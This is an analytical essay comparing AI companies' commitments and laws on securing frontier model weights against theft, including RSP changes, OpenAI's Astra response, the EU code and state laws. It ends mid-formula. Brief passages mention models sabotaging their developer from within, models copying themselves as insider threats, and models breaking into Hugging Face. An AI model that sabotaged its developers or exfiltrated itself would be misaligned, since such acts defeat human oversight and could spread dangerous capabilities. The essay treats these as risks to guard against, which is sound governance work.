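| **Trigger** | Help with chemical or biological weapons, risk of sabotage by the model, or automation of AI research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | A "Critical Capability Level" in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or AI research |
| **Protection** | At least ASL-3, plus research into stronger security | A list of controls at High; not yet specified at Critical | Level 2+ for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation; level 3 or 4 for AI research |
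| **Thieves** | Most attackers; ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state | "External and internal adversaries", with no class named | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups at 2+; leading state agencies at 4 |
| **Limit** | "Cannot make guarantees"; some duties depend on rivals | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones | May match rivals' security; weighs "costs to innovation" |
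| **If protection is not ready** | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all close rivals are well protected | At Critical, "halt further development" | Do not proceed, unless Google judges its security adequate anyway |
| **Type** | Mostly effort | Condition | Condition with exceptions |

### Which thieves count

Anthropic planned its ASL-3 security measures before it had a model that required them. Its October 2024 plan, still on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), included requiring more than one person to approve access to weights, planting fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeping its offices for listening devices.

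On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. The new version excluded every insider working for a state, and sophisticated insiders working for anyone else. Later that month, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, as it describes in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

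Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers the standard covered. The danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that the few employees who could steal a model made little difference to the risk. The other danger was that a model doing AI research might sabotage the company from within, which does not require theft.

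The second reason is sound, but the first is incomplete. One employee who posted the weights online would give everyone who downloaded them a model without safeguards. Anthropic's argument works better for an employee who sells the weights to a single buyer, because that adds few new users.

The change left ASL-3 weaker against insiders than RAND's similarly named SL3, which RAND expects to stop insiders too. Anthropic still guarded against its own staff, but it no longer promised that its defences would be good enough to stop the most capable employees.

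Google DeepMind has moved in the other direction. It first recommended a security level for each dangerous ability in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it defined level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2. The extra measures may include an insider-risk team, background checks, and exercises in which staff imitate a skilled attacker. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, counts the new level as an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little external accountability. Google also adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the lists of measures, so it could reach "level 3" without every measure RAND recommends for SL3.

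For a model at its High threshold, OpenAI promises a list of practices, including strictly limited access, round-the-clock monitoring, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, and regular outside audits. These are useful, and more specific than Meta's five pillars, but OpenAI does not name the class of thief they are meant to stop. A company could do everything on the list and still not know whether it would stop ten professional criminals or a hundred intelligence officers.

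The three companies make their weakest promises about theft by states. Google DeepMind accepts that a model with strong hacking skills might interest "well-resourced state actors", but recommends only level 2+ for it. It expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the harm after a theft, so it thinks stronger security would probably hold back innovation too much to be worthwhile. Mythos Preview gives reason to doubt this. It found flaws faster than companies could repair them, and a state with a stolen copy could use those flaws before they were fixed.

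For biological and chemical weapons, Google reasons that the people who would gain most from a model have limited resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. That is true of stealing it themselves, but they could still get the model if a more capable thief published or lost its copy.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic's policy once contained the clearest condition of the three. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The condition was still there in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety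 and security measures" that keep the risk acceptable.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this condition with a list of its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

The lists differ widely on preventing theft. If Heron could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect it at roughly RAND's SL4, against standard operations by leading state agencies. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more of the ways people could misuse the model. If Heron could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry also be able to stop malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. In that case, Anthropic itself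 plans to complete research projects on extreme security, keep central records of its AI development, and have other AI systems search those records for suspicious behaviour.

Anthropic said it made the change because, if a careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make for a model's safety.

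Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the new version left "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". Anthropic promises to make a good argument, he objected, and also decides which arguments are good. The first part of this criticism is slightly too strong, because an appendix to the policy contains two conditions for models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

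- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Rivals are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

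Both conditions are real, but Anthropic will rarely have to apply them. The first requires clear evidence of a lasting lead, which would be unusual because the leading American companies are so close together. The second requires strong evidence about the defences of every close competitor. Companies keep most of that information secret, and one careless competitor would be enough to release Anthropic from the condition.

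In a third situation, a competitor has introduced a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost or effort than the competitor's. Anthropic then promises "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay. Like Meta, Anthropic promises effort within a cost limit, but its limit is based on what the competitor has already spent, which is easier to check than what is "commercially practicable".

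Anthropic has been stricter in practice than in its written policy. In November 2026 it postponed training, partly to improve the protection of its weights, although the policy did not clearly require it to. The policy's April 2026 version had stated explicitly that Anthropic could pause in cases that the conditions do not cover. This freedom is useful, but outsiders cannot rely on it, because Anthropic can decide differently next time without breaking a promise.

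### Goals in place of requirements

The rewritten policy requires Anthropic to publish goals for its security work and to report whether it has met them. Anthropic calls these "public goals" rather than "hard commitments". In the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists the goals, Anthropic (2026) writes that it will maintain the rigour of its present protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This is a clear promise of effort, and it is more candid than a guarantee the company might be unable to keep.

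As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic's main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. It has not published the whole list because publishing it could help attackers. Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027. The improvements could therefore arrive several months after the model for which they matter most, and the policy would not require a delay for that reason alone.

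Another goal shows how quickly a company's view of what is feasible can change. In April 2026, Anthropic was planning a small prototype of its research systems under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside. In May it moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on the main security goal instead. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), early discussions had also left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built test environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", but it had done little on the corresponding physical security.

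If Anthropic's promise had ended with "insofar as is technically feasible", the company could have left out isolated networks in May without breaking it, because they seemed infeasible then. After five months of work, Anthropic concluded that they were feasible, at least for running models. It did that work because it had set itself a public goal, which is a reason to promise to investigate a measure even when it looks infeasible.

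Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. It was meant to detect attackers who alter a model, so it does not directly prevent copying. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all the text its models exchange internally, which revealed one harmless error.

### OpenAI's condition and the Astra model

Under its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI could develop a model further only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, not "critical." OpenAI also promised security tailored to models with high or critical risk before safeguards, to prevent exfiltration.

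Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical capability threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses at that level. Read literally, the commitment would let OpenAI resume development once it had specified the safeguards and controls, even if it had not implemented them. But the framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so specifying them should not be enough.

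OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it had not done so when it determined, on 7 August 2026, that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI on 18 August, describes the company's response to the determination. OpenAI isolated risky programs from the internet and from each other, reduced employees' and programs' standing access rights, and monitored all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. A significant number of tasks involving Astra stayed on hold until OpenAI had moved them to the more secure systems. Its largest planned training run also stayed on hold,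 while smaller-scale training continued.

OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) both that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient, so the formal rating no longer blocked release.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise is debatable. It delayed important work at considerable cost, more than a promise of effort would have required, but it did not stop all development of Astra after 7 August. On the most favourable reading, the duty to halt began only with the formal rating, and OpenAI had stronger requirements in place by then. But it had not yet published a general standard for Critical models, so outsiders could not compare Astra's protection with one. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new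 practices.

OpenAI also says little about theft in its public account of Astra. The company lists two ways the model could cause severe harm: malicious people could use it, or it could act without permission. A thief would fall into the first category, but the safeguards OpenAI describes there are refusals, filters and account monitoring, which a thief with the weights could remove or avoid. The network isolation and reduced access rights would also make theft harder, but OpenAI does not say whether it judged them sufficient for that purpose or what kind of thief it had in mind.

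### Costs and competitors

Google DeepMind weighs cost when it sets the security level, and publishes the result. It considers level 2+ enough for a model with dangerous hacking skills, and anyone can dispute the reasoning before such a model exists. Meta waits to weigh cost until it has a critical model, and its officers then decide in private.

Google and Meta also treat the most dangerous models in opposite ways. Google recommends level 4 for a model that can fully automate AI research, and argues that such models should have exceptional security even at "substantial innovation costs". Meta's exception for cost applies only at its highest threshold. But Google qualifies its recommendation by adding that the whole field must adopt level 4.

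Google's condition has a broad exception. A dangerous model may go forward if its weights have the recommended protection, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Google gives the example of security that matches or exceeds what other companies apply to similar models. Under this rule, two companies whose models call for level 3 but have only level 2+ could each cite the other's security to justify continuing, and neither would have to improve.

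OpenAI's written policy avoids that result. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Two companies following this rule could not both justify their positions by citing each other, but they could still take turns lowering their standards until they were just above those of the least careful company.

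Anthropic requires extra approval when its case for going ahead depends heavily on how little its model adds to the risk from other companies' models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe the competition and the steps it took to encourage regulation. These requirements are checks on how Anthropic decides and set no minimum level of security.

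Suppose that Heron can now do all the work of its developer's researchers at a similar cost, and that the company has reached SL3 but not SL4. The outcome would depend on whose framework it followed:

- **Anthropic's:** it could continue, unless it was clearly ahead or all its close competitors had strong protections.
- **OpenAI's:** it would have to halt until it had specified a Critical standard and had safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk. That standard might turn out to be lower than SL4.
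- **Google DeepMind's:** it would fall short of the recommended level, but could continue if it judged SL3 adequate, for example because its rivals had nothing better.

None of the three would have to wait for SL4 in every case.

### Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA

Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, only that of Naver, a South Korean company, had no measures to secure weights. The results for four other large American developers were:

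| Company | How it sorts models | Measures to secure weights | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Four levels of risk, from low to critical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | "Critical Capability Thresholds" | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds and other measures | Yes | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | By abilities, intended use and degree of autonomy | Yes | No | Yes |

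The last column matters most for theft, because a company that only halts deployment can keep a dangerous model on poorly protected machines indefinitely. By this measure, Microsoft's and NVIDIA's commitments are closer to a condition for proceeding, while Amazon's and xAI's commitments on weights are closer to a promise of effort.

Some of the company commitments METR quotes are also worded more loosely than others. Amazon's developers "will apply appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a threshold, which commits them to act but does not specify the safeguards. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", so it has not clearly promised to use them. Microsoft explains its levels in more detail. In biology, for example, a model is critical if it makes it much easier for a person with little skill to produce and use a known weapon.

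METR's comparison records whether a framework has a given element, not how strong the element is. Its results may also no longer hold. METR listed both Anthropic and Meta as having conditions for halting development, and both have since rewritten the relevant passages. The change was larger at Anthropic, which now has such conditions only in the two situations that depend on its competitors.

### Chinese developers and open weights

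None of the twelve companies is Chinese. As of December 2025, neither DeepSeek nor any of the other five companies that American agencies accused of distillation had published a framework that METR counted. They may well protect their unreleased models anyway, since they have competitors too.

For a developer like DeepSeek that publishes its best models, a promise to prevent theft would matter only until release. A promise to release models only under certain conditions would matter more, because publishing a dangerous model's weights makes them available to anyone who would have stolen them.

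Some developers that keep their strongest models closed have rules for releasing weights. Under OpenAI's rules, releasing a model's weights can require a new assessment, in which testers should fine-tune the model as an outsider could. Google DeepMind allows a model to go forward without the recommended security if the company itself judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. This exception covers even models that have reached a Critical Capability Level.

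Open releases can also lower the protection that closed models get. Google may reduce its recommended security level for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security, and published weights have no security. If DeepSeek released a model as capable as Heron, spending billions to guard Heron's data centre would make less sense.

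## What AI law requires and what outsiders can check

Similarly, a developer that follows the EU's code of practice for AI developers does not have to secure a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. It must protect the weights of more capable models to a stated standard. Laws in California and New York instead require large developers to publish a plan for protecting their weights and to follow it.

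Suppose Heron's developer writes in its framework that at most 20 employees can read the weights, but 60 can. If the law requires the company to follow its framework, it has broken the law even if all 60 are trustworthy and nobody has stolen anything. If it had written "a limited number of employees", it would probably have complied even with 400. If the law instead requires the company to protect the weights, the framework's wording matters much less than whether the protection is good enough for the danger.

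| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it binds** | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold |
| **Duty on weights** | Protect them adequately | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Much the same as in California |
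| **Limit by feasibility or cost** | None stated | None stated, but no minimum level of security either | As in California |
| **Start** | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Highest fine** | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

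### The EU code

The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models that pose a systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure they run on. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet this requirement. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance by other means.

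A company that signs must first define a "Security Goal", which lists the attackers its defences should stop. These must include an outside group of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major infrastructure for attacks, which is almost exactly the attacker in RAND's SL3. The company must also plan for insiders, who under the code include senior managers and models that copy themselves. It must add any other attackers it expects, given what the model can do. If Heron's main danger is its skill at hacking, the developer could hardly leave out foreign intelligence services.

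The code then lists objectives and a measure for each. Among other things, a signatory has to:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and use confidential computing "as appropriate"
- limit how fast data can leave through software that has access to the weights
- limit how many people can reach the weights without going through such restricted software
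- check the backgrounds of people who can read or change the weights

A signatory may replace a listed measure that does not suit its systems, but the replacement must achieve the same objective. The code contains no exception for cost. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and requires effort in proportion to the danger. Smaller companies may write shorter reports, but they get no general exemption from the security measures.

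The code also allows signatories to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, including the risk of theft. They write the criteria for this judgement themselves, a weakness the code shares with the companies' own frameworks. But they must justify the judgement in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

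Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. The Act still binds Meta for any model of this class that it offers in the EU, so Meta must show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

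Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could demand information, inspect models and order recalls from 2 August 2026. Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives 2027 as the start of enforcement for models already on the market when the duties began. The highest possible fine for Meta would be close to $5 billion, based on its 2024 revenue of about $165 billion. That exceeds the $3.5 billion price of Heron's package, so the threat of a fine could change a company's calculation if it thought the Commission was likely to impose one.

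### California and New York

Under SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum for those practices, so a company that accurately described weak security and followed its description would meet this duty. The legislature wrote in the preamble that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but it did not require due care.

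Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. It is unclear what counts as one violation, but even a hundred violations at the maximum penalty would cost Heron's developer less than 3% of the price of the security package.

A developer can also change a promise it no longer wants to keep. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a materially modified framework and a justification for the change. Meta rewrote its framework in April 2026, after the law took effect, and removed the rule limiting access to a small number of experts. Its change log did not mention the removal. If Meta uses this framework to comply with SB 53, and if the limit was a material part of it, the company probably owed the public a reason. However, a company can write a separate document for the law, as Anthropic did in December 2025. California may then be unable to enforce a promise that appears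 only in the company's better-known policy.

The rules on reporting theft differ more than the rules on preventing it. In California, a developer must report the theft of weights within 15 days, but only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service secretly copied Heron and no death or injury resulted, the developer would not have to tell the state, even if it found out. A signatory of the EU code has to report the same theft within five days of learning of it. New York's deadline for the incidents it covers is 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

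New York's law started out stricter. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* reports that the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". That was a duty to protect, though the word "unreasonable" would have let developers argue about cost. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law into line with California's, and signed them on 27 March 2026. The amended law seems to have replaced the duty to protect with a duty to publish and follow a framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

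New York could still become the stricter state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the broad power of the state's Department of Financial Services to make and enforce rules under the act. The law firm Alston & Bird says the department can set safety standards for frontier models. The department might, for example, require every developer to name in its framework the attackers it plans for.

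Legislators in California and New York dropped compulsory audits from their bills. An earlier version of California's bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own plans. Earlier drafts of New York's law also required outside audits, but the final law does not.

Both laws face federal opposition. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override both laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law if that happens.

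### Whether Meta's wording would be enough

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act prohibits a promise limited by feasibility and cost, so a developer could probably use Meta's clause and comply with both laws, as long as the rest of its framework described its security practices. An attorney general might still object that a description as general as Meta's five pillars does not explain how the developer secures its weights.

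The qualifier also makes a violation harder to prove. Two developers with identical security could make different promises in their frameworks. One might promise to keep out criminal syndicates, and the other to do so insofar as is commercially practicable. If a syndicate steals a model from each, the first has broken its promise, while the second can argue that better protection would have cost too much. California's law therefore gives developers who want to avoid fines a reason to promise less, although customers and the press may press them to promise more.

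The qualifier does not protect a company that never judged what was feasible and practicable. SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If Meta announced that it had protected a critical model as far as was practicable, and it emerged that nobody had estimated the cost of further measures, the attorney general could argue that the announcement was misleading.

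An employee may be the most likely person to reveal this. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they report to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe their employer has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send the employee monthly updates on the investigation. But these protections cover few people, and an accountant who knew the company had inflated a cost estimate might not qualify.

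Meta's clause would not satisfy the EU code, because it doesn't specify which attackers to defend against and lets the company leave a gap in its defences when closing it is too expensive. A company that has not signed the code is bound only by the AI Act's requirement that protection be "adequate". The Commission could find such a company's actual protection adequate, whatever the company promised in its framework. It could also reject "commercially impracticable" as an excuse for poor protection. The company might respond that adequacy must partly depend on cost, and it is not yet clear how a European court would decide.

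The code may also influence companies outside the EU. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested it could shape what people worldwide expect of developers. If most large developers adopt its measures, other companies will find it harder to argue that those measures are commercially impracticable.

### A study of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what twelve companies had committed to in their safety frameworks. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They took 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions.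 One researcher scored three of the areas, a second scored the fourth, and two others checked the results for consistency. The overall score is the average of the four areas.

| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% each |
| xAI, NVIDIA | 16% each |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

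The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so known methods could have closed much of the gap. Meta did best on describing how a threat could unfold, where its 41% was the highest score of all. It scored only 15% on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Meta's qualifier is also weakest there, because its officers judge in private what is practicable.

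Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores for phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". They found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do, judge whether its planned response was adequate, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be more useful to companies for improving their own practices than to outsiders for holding companies to account.

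The scores rate companies' written frameworks, so a company with excellent security but a short framework would score badly, and one that made detailed promises and ignored them would score well. xAI's framework, for example, committed it to share test results, but it released its model Grok 4 without a report on its tests. The study also checks only whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is strict enough. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't measure the share of the risk it has under control.

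The ranking also depends on the criteria. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism. Anthropic and Meta have rewritten their frameworks since the assessment, and their scores do not cover the new versions.

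### Evidence that a developer has done what is practicable

To check whether Heron's developer has kept a promise like Meta's, an outsider needs to know who the company was trying to stop, which protections it rejected, and whether the ones it adopted work.

The easiest step is to name an attacker, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could do it. In the example, an imaginary company must have security that meets RAND's SL3 before it develops a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR warns that the example's protections may not be sufficient, but an outsider could at least test whether the company had them. Nobody can check whether protection goes as far as is practicable until the developer says what that means.

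The second kind of evidence is a record of the measures that the developer considered. For the three that Heron's security team proposed, it might look like this:

| Measure | Decision | Reason | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the number of people who can read the weights from 400 to 20 | Adopted | Cheap and feasible | None needed |
| Keep Heron on machines with no outside connection | Rejected as impracticable | The company would lose all income from hosted access | Bandwidth cap |
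| Check every chip for tampering by a state | Rejected as infeasible | No reliable method exists | Buy from two suppliers and review the decision in six months |

A reviewer can investigate each rejected measure. If a competitor sells access to a similar model and has adopted a measure that Heron's developer called impracticable, the developer has to explain the difference. The developer should write and date the entries before anything goes wrong, because after a theft it would be tempted to invent a reason for every missing protection. Similarly, signatories of the EU code must already keep track of their key decisions and tell the AI Office why any substitute achieves the same objective as the measure it replaces.

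A security specialist can judge whether a measure is feasible, but may not be able to tell whether the company has overstated the cost. The reviewers would also need someone who can examine forecasts of sales and delays. Security audits do not normally include this work, although it may be the most important part of a review under Meta's clause.

The developer could test its protections by hiring an outside team to try to copy a worthless file that is as large as Heron and guarded in the same way. A success would show that the protections have a serious flaw, but a failure is less informative. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts would still all fail about 35% of the time. The developer would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 1%.

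Hired attackers also have to obey the law, so they can't blackmail an engineer or tamper with chips at the factory, and they seldom have a year to spend on an attack. Their tests are therefore good evidence of whether a developer's security would stop criminals with ordinary means, but much weaker evidence of whether it would stop the best-resourced states. Passing a test also doesn't show that the developer did everything practicable, because it may have refused a cheap measure that would have stopped a stronger thief.

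The EU code calls for frequent attack exercises of this kind "as appropriate", which gives companies a lot of freedom. It requires outside security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company presumably judges that itself. The code is stricter about testing what a model can do. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators for these tests unless the model is similar to one already found safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

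### What to publish and what to show in confidence

Publishing all of this evidence would help thieves. The record of rejected measures would help them most, because it lists the gaps in the defences. Technical details can help them too. If the developer disclosed that an alarm goes off when more than 10 gigabytes an hour leave the network, an intruder could stay just below the limit and copy Heron in about a week.

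A developer could publish other facts that would reveal little to an attacker. These include the class of attacker it plans for, the size of its access list, the number of measures it has rejected because of cost, and the date of the last outside test. A thief might learn from these that the company does not expect to stop theft by a state, but a capable state could probably find that out anyway.

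An auditor could read the rest under a duty of secrecy and publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supports the company's claims. The opinion should say whether the auditor saw the cost estimates and disagreed with any rejection. The auditor also has to be independent, which the EU code defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A firm that earned most of its income from the developer would not qualify. A regulator could choose the auditor to make favouritism less likely.

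Regulators can also read the evidence. Signatories of the EU code must give the AI Office their Security Goal and a description of all their protections, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. They publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. In California, developers may remove details from the published framework to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general could use it in a later case, but nobody in government has to read it before then.

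Giving everything to a regulator works only if the regulator has staff who can understand it. In Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety and security chapter call for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with much better pay to attract specialists. An office that holds descriptions of every leading developer's defences is also an attractive target for spies. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive documents at the company without taking copies.

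Heron's developer could also publish a hash of its decision record each time it adds an entry, a method Anthropic used for unrepaired software flaws. The hashes would reveal nothing about the defences. If someone later stole Heron, investigators could check the record against the hashes to see whether the company had changed its reasons after the theft.

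## Whether the qualifier is justified

If Heron's developer keeps a dated record of its decisions, an auditor can tell whether it protected the model as far as was practicable. But the developer could pass that audit and still have promised too little. People can defend a limited promise by arguing that nobody can do the impossible, that a company ruined by its own caution would be replaced by a less careful one, or that one company's security achieves little while its rivals leave equally dangerous models badly guarded.

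### Nobody can do the impossible

The simplest defence of the qualifier runs as follows:

1. Nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do.
2. No developer can yet protect a model in everyday use against the best-resourced states.
3. An unlimited promise to prevent theft would therefore bind Heron's developer to the impossible, so the promise needs an exception.

Philosophers shorten the opening premise to "ought implies can", and few would reject it here. The claim about states is also well supported. RAND made it in 2024, and the SL5 Task Force hopes to change that only by 2028 or 2029. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's 2026 policy, also thinks SL5 is not yet achievable.

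But these premises concern a developer that keeps and uses Heron. A zoo that cannot build a cage strong enough for a tiger has no duty to build one, but it can decline to keep a tiger. Heron's developer can likewise choose not to train the model, stop working on it or delete it. It could therefore always keep a promise to either protect Heron or delete it.

These choices protect against theft to different degrees. If the company never trains Heron, there is nothing to steal, but the company has to foresee the danger before training begins. If it pauses development, Heron becomes no more capable and fewer people need access, but a thief can still take the existing weights. Deleting the weights prevents their theft if the company finds every copy and nobody has already stolen one. Deletion also throws away a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which is a large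 loss but one the company can afford.

Amodei's remark that stopping AI development is "infeasible and undesirable" does not contradict this, because he accepts that his own company is able to stop. His reasons for not stopping concern what would happen if it did. In the same passage, he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

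The argument also supports only the "technically feasible" part of Meta's phrase. A measure that Meta could buy but finds too expensive is still possible, so "commercially practicable" needs a different defence.

### A less careful developer could take over

Competition provides one:

1. Full protection would cost Heron's developer so much that it would fall behind.
2. A less careful developer would take its place.
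3. The world would be in more danger with that developer ahead.
4. The careful developer should therefore limit what it gives up for security.

Anthropic used this reasoning when it replaced its promise to pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes a broader version of the argument, that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

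This argument holds only if the cost is close to ruinous, and many security measures cost far less. Anthropic could buy Heron's $3.5 billion package with less than 3% of the money it had on hand, and its shares rose after it announced a six-week delay. If a rule prevented a company from training across several data centres for years, the company might well lose its position. But Meta's clause could also excuse it from measures that would merely reduce its profits.

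The replacement also has to be worse by a large enough margin. Suppose that without a security delay, theft of Heron carries a 4% risk of catastrophe, and that the delay reduces this to 1%. If a less careful rival takes the lead during the delay, the risk is 7%. The delay then makes the world safer as long as the chance of being overtaken is below

(risk without delay − risk with delay) ÷ (rival's risk − risk with delay)

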